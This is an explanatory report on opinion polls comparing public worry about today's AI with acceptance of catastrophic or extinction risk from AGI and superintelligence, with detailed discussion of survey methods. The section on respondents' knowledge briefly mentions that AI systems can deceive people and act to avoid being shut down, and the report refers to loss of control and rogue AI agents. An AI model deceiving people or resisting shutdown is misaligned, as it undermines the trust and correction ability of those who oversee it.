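# Public concern about today's AI and public acceptance of risk from artificial general intelligence

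## What is the gap, and how can it be measured?

Most people in the countries polled worry about harms they attribute to artificial intelligence (AI) already in use, such as job loss, deepfakes and harm to children. Fewer think a more general and more capable AI could realistically cause a catastrophe, and fewer still vote on that belief. Pollsters have studied this gap mostly in the United States, with some work in Britain and elsewhere.

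### Chatbots, general AI and superintelligence

The AI that most people have used is a language model, such as ChatGPT, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 29% said they think first of chatbots when they think of AI. Another 8% think of robots and science fiction, and the remaining answers vary widely, including image generators and search engines. About half of adults do not use chatbots. When pollsters ask about "AI" without explaining the word, respondents therefore have different things in mind.

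Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and applies the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and so is a poor standard. Industry leaders use the term more loosely. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

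Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers any intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. The route from AGI to superintelligence is usually described as a feedback loop in which people build a machine about as capable as themselves, that machine designs a better one, and so on.

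Because the terms are unfamiliar and contested, some pollsters replace them with descriptions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults about two kinds of AI. It first described "expert-level AI", which could run a scientific project or diagnose illness as well as a skilled professional, and then "superhuman AI", which would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

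A person can fear today's AI and dismiss the risk from AGI without contradiction. Present harms are easy to picture. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on a national poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is job loss. He can already see self-driving trucks on Interstate 35. When he talks about machines turning on people, he refers to *The Terminator* and adds, "I don't know where it's going to land." To expect a catastrophe from AGI, he would have to accept several further claims, including that such systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend and that nobody will manage to stop them.

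Experience with chatbots can make people more worried about today's AI and less worried about artificial general intelligence, or the reverse. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI (2022) warned that the model sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Someone who has caught such mistakes has good reason both to worry about a chatbot that gives medical advice and to doubt that its successors will outwit humanity. A satisfied user may find today's chatbot harmless but be alarmed by how quickly the technology is improving.

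### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as when a scammer clones a voice. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. It lists job losses and the erosion of human autonomy separately as systemic risks, since both can happen without malicious intent or a malfunction.

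These categories do not match the division between present and future AI. Existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future, could come from people misusing AI or from systems that escape human control. A group that used AI to build a weapon, for example, might kill enormous numbers of people even though the system followed every instruction. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI could cause a catastrophe may be thinking of terrorists or of runaway machines, and the pollster can't tell which without asking.

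### How the subject reached the public

Survey research on general AI predates today's chatbots. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults and remarked that public opinion had so far had little influence on the conversation among technologists and policymakers. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The report's *High-level machine intelligence* chapter, published by the Center for the Governance of AI, gives the results. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028 and an 88% chance by 2068. AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2016 expected them much later, with even odds only by 2061. The public had no firm view on whether to build the machines, with 31% in favour, 27% against,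 and the rest neutral or unsure. About a third (34%) expected the effect on humanity to be harmful, including 12% who chose the answer that mentioned possible extinction.

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on November 30, 2022. That year, 26% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The share had risen to 47% by 2025 and has barely changed since.

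Two open letters followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* mixed the two concerns, asking in consecutive sentences whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than 31,000 people signed it.

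The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, took the opposite course in May with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority and mentions no other risk from AI. The organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks while so many others were under discussion. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hendrycks, the center's director, still raised both concerns in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he listed "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks and asked governments to confront the threat from future systems as well.

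The Future of Life Institute launched a third appeal on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a repost of the launch announcement, names supporters as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. More than 134,000 people have now signed. The demand for buy-in gave opinion polls a new role by making public opinion a condition for lifting the ban. The institute released the Bryson Gillette survey at the same time, so the main poll on that condition came from the organisation that had set it.

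### Five attitudes that commentary runs together

Commentary tends to use "fear of AI" as a label for at least five separate attitudes, and a single person can score high on some and low on others. Carol, an invented respondent, is a payroll clerk in Ohio.

| Attitude | A question that would measure it | Carol's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unease about AI | How concerned are you about AI in daily life? | Very. A caller with a cloned voice nearly cheated her father. |
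| Belief that AGI will arrive | When, if ever, will AI match human experts at most tasks? | Within ten years |
| Acceptance of AGI risk | How likely is such AI to cause a catastrophe? | Perhaps one chance in twenty |
| Salience | What are the most important issues facing the country? | Prices, then health care |
| Support for a policy | Should governments ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe? | Yes |

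Carol's answers are consistent. A one-in-twenty chance of disaster is reason enough to want a ban that requires no sacrifice from her, and she can still care more about prices because she has to buy groceries every week. But a pollster who asked her only about unease would place her in an alarmed majority, one who asked only about the likelihood of catastrophe would call her a sceptic, and one who asked only about national issues would not learn that she had a view on AI. Her answers show a gap between her unease and her acceptance of AGI risk, another between accepting the risk and caring about it more than about prices, and a third, in the opposite direction, between the low priority she gives the subject and her firm support for a ban.

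Real respondents show the same differences. Zhang and Dafoe found a correlation of 0.61 between support for developing AI and support for developing high-level machine intelligence. The two attitudes therefore share a little over a third of their variation (0.61 squared), so they are related but far from interchangeable. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67% expected developers to build superhuman AI, while 64% thought they should never do so, or should do so only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. At least 31% of the sample must hold both views, which means they foresee a technology they do not want on current terms.

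People can also want to prioritise preventing a disaster that they think will probably not happen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of people who came to a Harvard book talk on extinction from AI. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 people in the matched sample put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or more, while 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. At least a third of the sample therefore put the chance below 40% but still wanted reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority.

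Agreement that an issue is a priority is weaker than salience, which is the issue's importance relative to others. About 8 in 10 adults in the Associated Press poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Nothing stopped them from calling everything important. To measure salience, a pollster has to limit the answers, usually by asking for the top one or two issues. An open-ended question requires respondents to think of AI unprompted, while a forced choice makes them pick between stated alternatives. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes a move from single approval questions towards scales that separate bias, misinformation and other concerns, and warns that national averages can still hide groups who combine those concerns in different ways.

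### Samples, weights and margins

Who answers a poll matters as much as the questions. For a random sample, a pollster draws names, telephone numbers or addresses by chance from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew Research Center, for example, recruits its panel by post from a random draw of home addresses. An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers, many recruited through advertisements or websites that reward them for taking surveys. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind in 2021 against 28 figures from official sources. The random samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

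Much of the extra error came from what Pew calls "bogus respondents", who click through without reading and mostly answer yes. About 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. These respondents distort estimates of rare opinions most. If 8% of a sample says yes to anything, a belief that 3% of the sincere respondents hold will show up at about 11%. In December 2023 an opt-in poll put Holocaust denial among Americans under 30 at 20%; Pew Research Center repeated the question on its random panel and got 3%. YouGov ran the first poll, and Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* explains that YouGov builds its samples from an opt-in panel. YouGov also ran the fieldwork for Zhang and Dafoe, which is a reason for some caution about the 12% who chose the extinction answer, although people who always say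 yes have less effect on a scale with several options.

Pollsters correct lopsided samples by weighting. If young adults make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each young respondent counts double. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people for Zhang and Dafoe, matched them down to 2,000 on gender, age, race and education, and then weighted the result, partly by vote in the 2016 presidential election, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. Weighting can only correct imbalances in traits that the pollster has measured. If people who enjoy thinking about technology are more likely to join a panel, weighting by age and education will not correct their overrepresentation. The Harvard audience is the extreme case, with a median estimate of the risk before the talk of around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023.

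A poll's margin of error is the range around its result within which the true answer probably lies. *How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) calls it "wiggle room". For a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* of whom give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 2.2 points for 2,000 people and an even split. Weighting widens the margin. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,320 adults about AI in summer 2026, the formula gave 2.7 points, but the center reported 3.48 after allowing for its weights, which is the margin for a simple random sample of about 790 people. Bryson Gillette also weighted its survey but stated a margin of 2.2 points, which is what the formula gives for 2,000 people without weighting, so the real margin is somewhat larger.

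A correctly calculated margin of error covers only random sampling error. It leaves out the effects of question wording and of people who never answer. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris checked 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 against the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, when only 5% should have. Election pollsters learn afterwards how wrong they were, but there is no official count of how many people believe that AGI could end in catastrophe, so a pollster who gets that number wrong may never find out.

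## What worries people about the AI they already use?

In June 2026, 52% of American adults said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people on June 22–28. When Pew first asked, in November 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited. Pew reports the results as one trend, although the wording has changed a little. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) points out that the 2021 version gave a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs".

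### When the worry grew

Nearly all of the rise in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned than excited went from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Many Americans first heard about ChatGPT in 2023, and two prominent open letters on AI risk appeared that year, but we can't tell from the series whether either caused the rise.

The overall share of adults who are concerned stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

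Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that concern fell and then rose again, a dip that Pew did not record. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share choosing harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in May 2026, when Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults. Both Gallup and Pew found that concern has grown among young adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people under 30 who said AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

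Quinnipiac University's telephone polls found the steepest recent rise in concern. In April 2025, 44% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure was 55% among the 1,397 adults surveyed on March 19–23, 2026, for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Some of the increase on daily life looks like undecided people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good fell by four. When Quinnipiac repeated the daily-life question in September 2026, 53% expected more harm, no real change from March.

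The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found little movement during 2026. It asks what impact AI will have on the United States over the next ten years. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers 1,330 adults interviewed between February 17 and March 20, of whom 42% expected a negative impact and 17% a positive one. In the second wave, from June 16 to July 19, the figures were 39% and 18%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center puts the 95% confidence interval for the change in the negative share at anything from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4. Most respondents took part in both waves, and their two answers correlated at 0.64, so plenty of individuals changed their minds even though the total hardly moved. (Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose by 12 points over the same months.)

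### Privacy, jobs and deepfakes

Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life over its two survey waves. People were most pessimistic about personal privacy, with 69% expecting a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Children's safety online was next (61% negative), followed by jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online news (51%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%).

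Voters in a Fox News poll had similar priorities. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of 1,001 registered voters interviewed on April 17–20 thought AI hurts people's privacy, while 13% thought it helps. For job creation, 56% thought it hurts and 21% thought it helps; for the national economy, the figures were 42% and 27%. The published results don't cover wages, although the headline mentions paychecks.

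Three other pollsters have asked specifically about the number of jobs, and all three have seen pessimism grow:

| Pollster | Period asked about | Expect fewer jobs, earlier poll | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Next 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (May) |
| Pew Research Center | Next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | None given | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |

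Pew's figure is not the highest, even though its question gives AI twice as long to replace people as Gallup's does. This may be because Pew's respondents could answer "not sure", and 14% did. Only 5% of people in Pew's survey and 7% in Quinnipiac's expect AI to add jobs.

The worry that ranks first in a survey depends partly on which worries are listed. *Study Report*, by Travis M., published by the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans recruited online. They rated 16 concerns, in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, including deepfakes, ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job losses. Autonomous weapons ranked sixth and bias and discrimination tenth. Superintelligence ranked 13th, one place above low-quality AI content, and the possibility that AI systems might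 suffer ranked last. The list had no separate item for data privacy or children's safety, which topped Annenberg's results, so the study can't show that Americans worry more about deepfakes than about either.

The ranking also makes the concerns look further apart than they are. Fifteen of the 16 averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and only AI suffering fell below it. The top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve, but many neighbouring items had overlapping confidence intervals. Superintelligence could easily have ranked above or below the items next to it, and its low rank doesn't mean participants dismissed it.

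People who worried about one AI issue tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Half the participants read just a one-sentence definition of each concern. The other half also read a longer description with examples, which raised average concern by only 0.14 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

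### Who worries more

People's backgrounds and beliefs only weakly predict how worried they are about AI. Travis M. tried to predict each participant's average concern from a dozen traits, including age, gender, education, income, religiosity and political views. Together, these traits explained 8% of the variation. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more worried. Conservatives were a little less concerned about inequality and bias, but political views did not predict overall concern. The study had 403 online volunteers, so it could have missed small differences.

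Party seems to matter more now than it did in June 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited that month. A year later, Roser reports, the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry at all. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, a gap of 21 points. The gap shrinks to 11 points when the "somewhat concerned" are included, at 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in strong concern, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious on September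 18–21.

### More use, more worry

Americans have grown more worried about AI while using it more. According to Pew Research Center, 33% of adults had used a chatbot in 2024 and 49% were using them in February 2026, though the question changed in between. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the 11 months between two Quinnipiac University polls. In the March poll, 76% still thought they could trust what AI tells them only some of the time or hardly ever, about the same as a year before. And 28% had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated.

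In Annenberg's summer survey, the people who had used AI most often in the past month were the least pessimistic about the country's future. This suggests that using AI doesn't in itself make people worry about it, even though young adults use chatbots more than older adults and are also more likely to expect AI to harm society.

| Share expecting a negative impact over ten years | Never used AI in past month | Light users | Heavy users |
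|---|---|---|---|
| On the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| On education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| On children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| On the accuracy of online news | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| On jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| On personal privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The 25-point difference in the first row is far too large to be sampling error, even with only 253 non-users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more, and this kind of survey can't separate the two effects.

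More surprisingly, the last two rows show that heavy users are as likely as non-users to expect harm to jobs and privacy, though fewer of them expect the harm to be severe. This may be because people who use a chatbot every day can see whether it helps with homework, but not what the company does with their conversations or whether employers will hire fewer people next year.

Quinnipiac's results by self-rated knowledge are mixed too. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Yet 61% of those who said they knew hardly anything expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, compared with 54% of those who said they knew a great deal. Travis M. found no relationship between knowledge and concern.

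### Worse for society than for me

People expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% predicted a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% a negative effect on them personally. In the Fox News poll, 38% thought AI hurts people's daily lives and 30% thought it hurts their own, while 43% said it made no difference to them. The Clearer Thinking study compared each participant's two answers and found that 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, while only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

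The difference between people's concern for society and for themselves is largest on jobs. In March 2026, 70% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Generation Z, which Quinnipiac defines as adults born from 1997 onwards, was the most pessimistic about the job market. In that group, 81% expected fewer opportunities, while about a quarter of those with jobs were concerned about their own.

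Here too, the wording of the question affects the result. Annenberg, polling at about the same time, found that 41% of employed adults were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. That covers more than jobs becoming obsolete, since many people could have their hours cut and still keep their jobs.

Some of this may be wishful thinking, but both beliefs can be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be correct, and so would the nine workers in ten who expected to keep theirs.

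### Britain and other countries

Britons, too, are more pessimistic about the job market than about their own jobs. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 56% of Britons think AI will make the job market worse over the next three to five years, while 22% of workers think it is likely to replace them in their current job within five years. Britain is also one of the more anxious countries in Ipsos' annual survey. Products and services that use AI make 62% of Britons nervous and 29% excited, compared with averages of 50% and 51% across the 32 countries. The averages add up to more than 100% because respondents can report both feelings, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* says many do.

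Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. Pew Research Center asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI*, published in October 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally, according to IT-Online. The United States was among the most worried countries, along with Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were mainly concerned.

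Brazil is on that list even though Ipsos describes Latin Americans as more excited about AI than average, which is a reason to be wary of broad regional claims. Pew asked about AI in daily life, while Ipsos asked about products and services.

Pessimism about jobs is more widespread. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a later Pew survey of 37 countries. Concern about AI was especially common in high-income countries, but overall, more people expected job losses than job growth.

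## How many people accept that more advanced AI could threaten humanity?

In spring 2026, 45% of American adults were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In September, after a summer of reports about rogue AI agents, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Different pollsters asked the two questions in different words, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure a change of opinion.

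Both questions measure concern, which only roughly indicates what people believe. Fewer pollsters have asked people how large they think the danger is.

### One question since 2023

The longest series comes from a single YouGov question, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), in which respondents rate their concern that AI could cause the end of the human race on Earth. They can choose from four levels of concern or say they are not sure.

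| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by about ten points between April 2023 and March 2025, then rose by 6 points by June 2025. The fall is too large to be sampling error, since 20,810 people answered in April 2023 and YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,132 in March 2025. The rise is less certain because it barely exceeds the margin of error for the difference between the March and June polls. YouGov (2025) puts the June poll's margin at about 4 points, and the March poll had the same margin, so the margin for the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points.

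The poll results aren't perfectly comparable. YouGov surveyed adults in 2023 and adult citizens from 2025. In spring 2026 the question was the last of the 30 that YouGov published, and it came after questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons and the military's use of AI. Those questions could have made people gloomier.

The share of Americans who are very concerned about extinction has been steadier than the total share who are concerned. Where YouGov has published the breakdown, it was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in spring 2026. In spring 2026, 38% were not very concerned or not at all concerned, and 18% were not sure.

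The spring 2026 survey also shows the gap between concern about present harms and concern about extinction within one sample. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people about 15 other possible results of AI, using the same scale of concern. Each person saw a random ten of the 15.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
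| A decline in human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Bias ranked last among the 15, but the share of people concerned about it was still 20 percentage points higher than the share concerned about extinction. The second row is the most telling for this subject because a decline in human oversight, which concerns 80% of people, is a mild form of the loss of control that some researchers fear. At least a third of respondents must be concerned about declining oversight but not about extinction.

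Age and sex make almost no difference to concern about extinction. In the same survey, 45% of men and 46% of women were concerned, and every age group fell between 43% and 48%. Education matters slightly more, mainly because graduates are more willing to give an opinion. Among people without a degree, 46% were concerned and 22% were not sure, compared with 43% and 10% of graduates. Excluding the undecided, 59% of non-graduates and 47% of graduates were concerned.

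### Liberals and conservatives move apart

Until recently, political views made little difference either. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

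It is hard to say when liberals became more concerned. In spring 2026, YouGov found 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned, a difference well within the margin of error for groups of 300 to 400 people. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. The national share was no higher than in April 2023. Either most of the rise among liberals came after that spring, or it came earlier and moderates became less concerned over the same period. Also, many Democrats call themselves moderate, so the gap between liberals and conservatives can be wide even when the gap between the parties is narrow.

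An earlier 2026 YouGov poll did find a party gap when it asked about the possibility that any technology would end the human race, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned. The total was 41%, slightly below the 45% who were concerned about AI alone that spring. Concern about technology in general should be at least as high, since it includes AI, so the difference may be chance, or naming AI may bring a particular disaster to mind. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else, at 43%.

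Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a similar political shift in a different attitude, confidence that AI would act in the public interest. The researchers surveyed 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026, as part of a project that began in late 2024. Over the course of the project, the share of Democrats who were confident fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The national figure hardly moved and stood at 46%.

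The sample came from online volunteers, matched to the population on traits such as age, race and region, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the project used online surveys throughout, and a flaw in the method would have to affect Democrats and Republicans in opposite ways to produce the reversal.

Partisans may be taking their cues from the president. A Democrat was president when the Rutgers project began, and President Trump has since promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings that it could end humanity. That would explain why Republicans gained confidence in AI and Democrats lost it. It explains less well why conservatives in the YouGov series became no less concerned about extinction. Trust in AI and fear of extinction may be separate matters, since a Republican can believe that AI companies are good for the country and still think that a much more powerful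 system might go badly wrong.

### Answers to a survey that defined its terms

YouGov's question doesn't specify how AI might end the human race or what kind of AI would do it. In contrast, the survey Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025 had respondents read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI, each with a list of abilities, before the main questions.

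Respondents read that expert-level AI could do work such as writing critical software, drafting contracts and running a company's long-term plans. Superhuman AI, they read, could outmanoeuvre human organisations, invent new technologies and design better versions of itself. They were also told that companies were trying to build both, and that critics warned of "significant" risks from expert-level AI and "extreme" risks from superhuman AI. Each description included a sentence giving proponents' view of the benefits.

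These descriptions make the answers easier to interpret, but they also introduce ideas that some respondents had never considered. In the description of superhuman AI, respondents read that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few accepted this, so respondents were not simply repeating what they had read.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI to exist within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Three-quarters thought developers would eventually build expert-level AI. Another 15% thought technical obstacles or governments would prevent it, and 23% thought the same of superhuman AI.

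Bryson Gillette then listed possible benefits and asked whether each was a good or bad reason to develop the technology. For expert-level AI, 83% called curing diseases a good reason, and 70% said the same of faster economic growth. The figures were lower for superhuman AI. The most popular reason was solving major scientific challenges, which 67% called a good reason, while 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death.

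The same respondents rated risks as reasons not to develop each kind of AI:

| Risk | Kind of AI | Good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | Superhuman | 66% |
| Systems becoming impossible to control | Superhuman | 66% |
| Concentration of power in its creator | Superhuman | 65% |
| Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | Expert-level | 64% |
| Military surveillance and automated weapons | Expert-level | 61% |
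| Mass unemployment | Expert-level | 61% |

The 66% of Americans in the first row agreed that extinction would be a good reason not to build superhuman AI, but they don't necessarily expect it to threaten extinction. Someone who put the chance at one in a million could still agree. The 23% who called it a bad reason are harder to explain. Some of them probably thought the danger was imaginary, and others may have been confused by a question about good reasons *not* to do something.

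The Future of Life Institute correctly reports that the reasons against advanced AI with the most support all concerned extinction, human enfeeblement or concentration of power. However, the highest rating among all 12 risks was only seven points above the lowest. Respondents who had read about both kinds of AI gave extinction and mass unemployment nearly equal weight as objections, whereas YouGov's respondents were much more concerned about jobs.

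Another question comes closer to measuring acceptance of AGI risk. Respondents estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if its makers developed it without proper safeguards. Two-thirds answered 61 or more, and about half thought such harm very likely. But "significant harm" could mean either mass unemployment or extinction, and the question covers only AI developed without proper safeguards, so a respondent who trusts regulators to require them could answer 90 without being worried.

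Around half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. If two-thirds think unsafe development would probably do significant harm and half expect development to be unsafe, at least one person in six must believe both, and as many as half could.

Respondents who knew more about AI were more concerned. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 things that AI can or can't do and sorted them into three groups. In the best-informed group, which made up 24% of the sample, 67% thought significant harm very likely without safeguards, compared with 30% in the least-informed group. The corresponding figures for extinction as a reason not to build superhuman AI were 79% and 48%.

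Part of this pattern comes from the choice of test questions. Respondents got credit for knowing, among other things, that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who has heard that an AI system tried to avoid a shutdown probably heard it from someone who found it alarming. A test with questions only about translation and film recommendations might show a weaker link.

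People who *said* they knew a lot about AI had views closer to those of the low scorers. They were more sympathetic to technology companies than the high scorers were, and 36% of them expected something to prevent superhuman AI, compared with 15% of the high scorers. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they correctly judged only 49% of 12 statements about it, compared with 48% for all respondents.

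The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its summary of the results describes a "clear disconnect" between what leading AI companies are trying to build and what the American public wants. The institute also says that, to its knowledge, this is the first large public survey of American attitudes to developing systems of the type often called AGI and superintelligence. Zhang and Dafoe had asked 2,000 Americans about developing high-level machine intelligence years earlier, though without separating expert-level from superhuman systems. The institute's campaign gives it an interest in alarming results, and the mention of "extreme" risks in the description shown to respondents may have helped produce them. However, the questions are public, and they gave respondents as many chances to endorse benefits as risks.

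### Will AI overtake people?

People who think AI will never outdo humans have less reason to fear losing control of it. YouGov regularly asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* identifies this survey as one of the few sources that track opinion on AI over time, since most surveys are one-offs.

In spring 2026, YouGov also asked how likely AI is to eventually become more intelligent than people. Ten percent said it already is, 20% thought it very likely and 24% somewhat likely, a total of 54%. Twenty-seven percent thought it unlikely and 19% were not sure. Belief that AI will surpass human intelligence is somewhat more common than concern that it will end the human race.

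But people expect much less of AI at particular kinds of work. YouGov asked the same respondents to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks, now and in ten years. Four of the tasks resemble abilities in Bryson Gillette's description of expert-level AI.

| Task | AI is at least equal to professionals now | AI will be at least equal in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
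| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |

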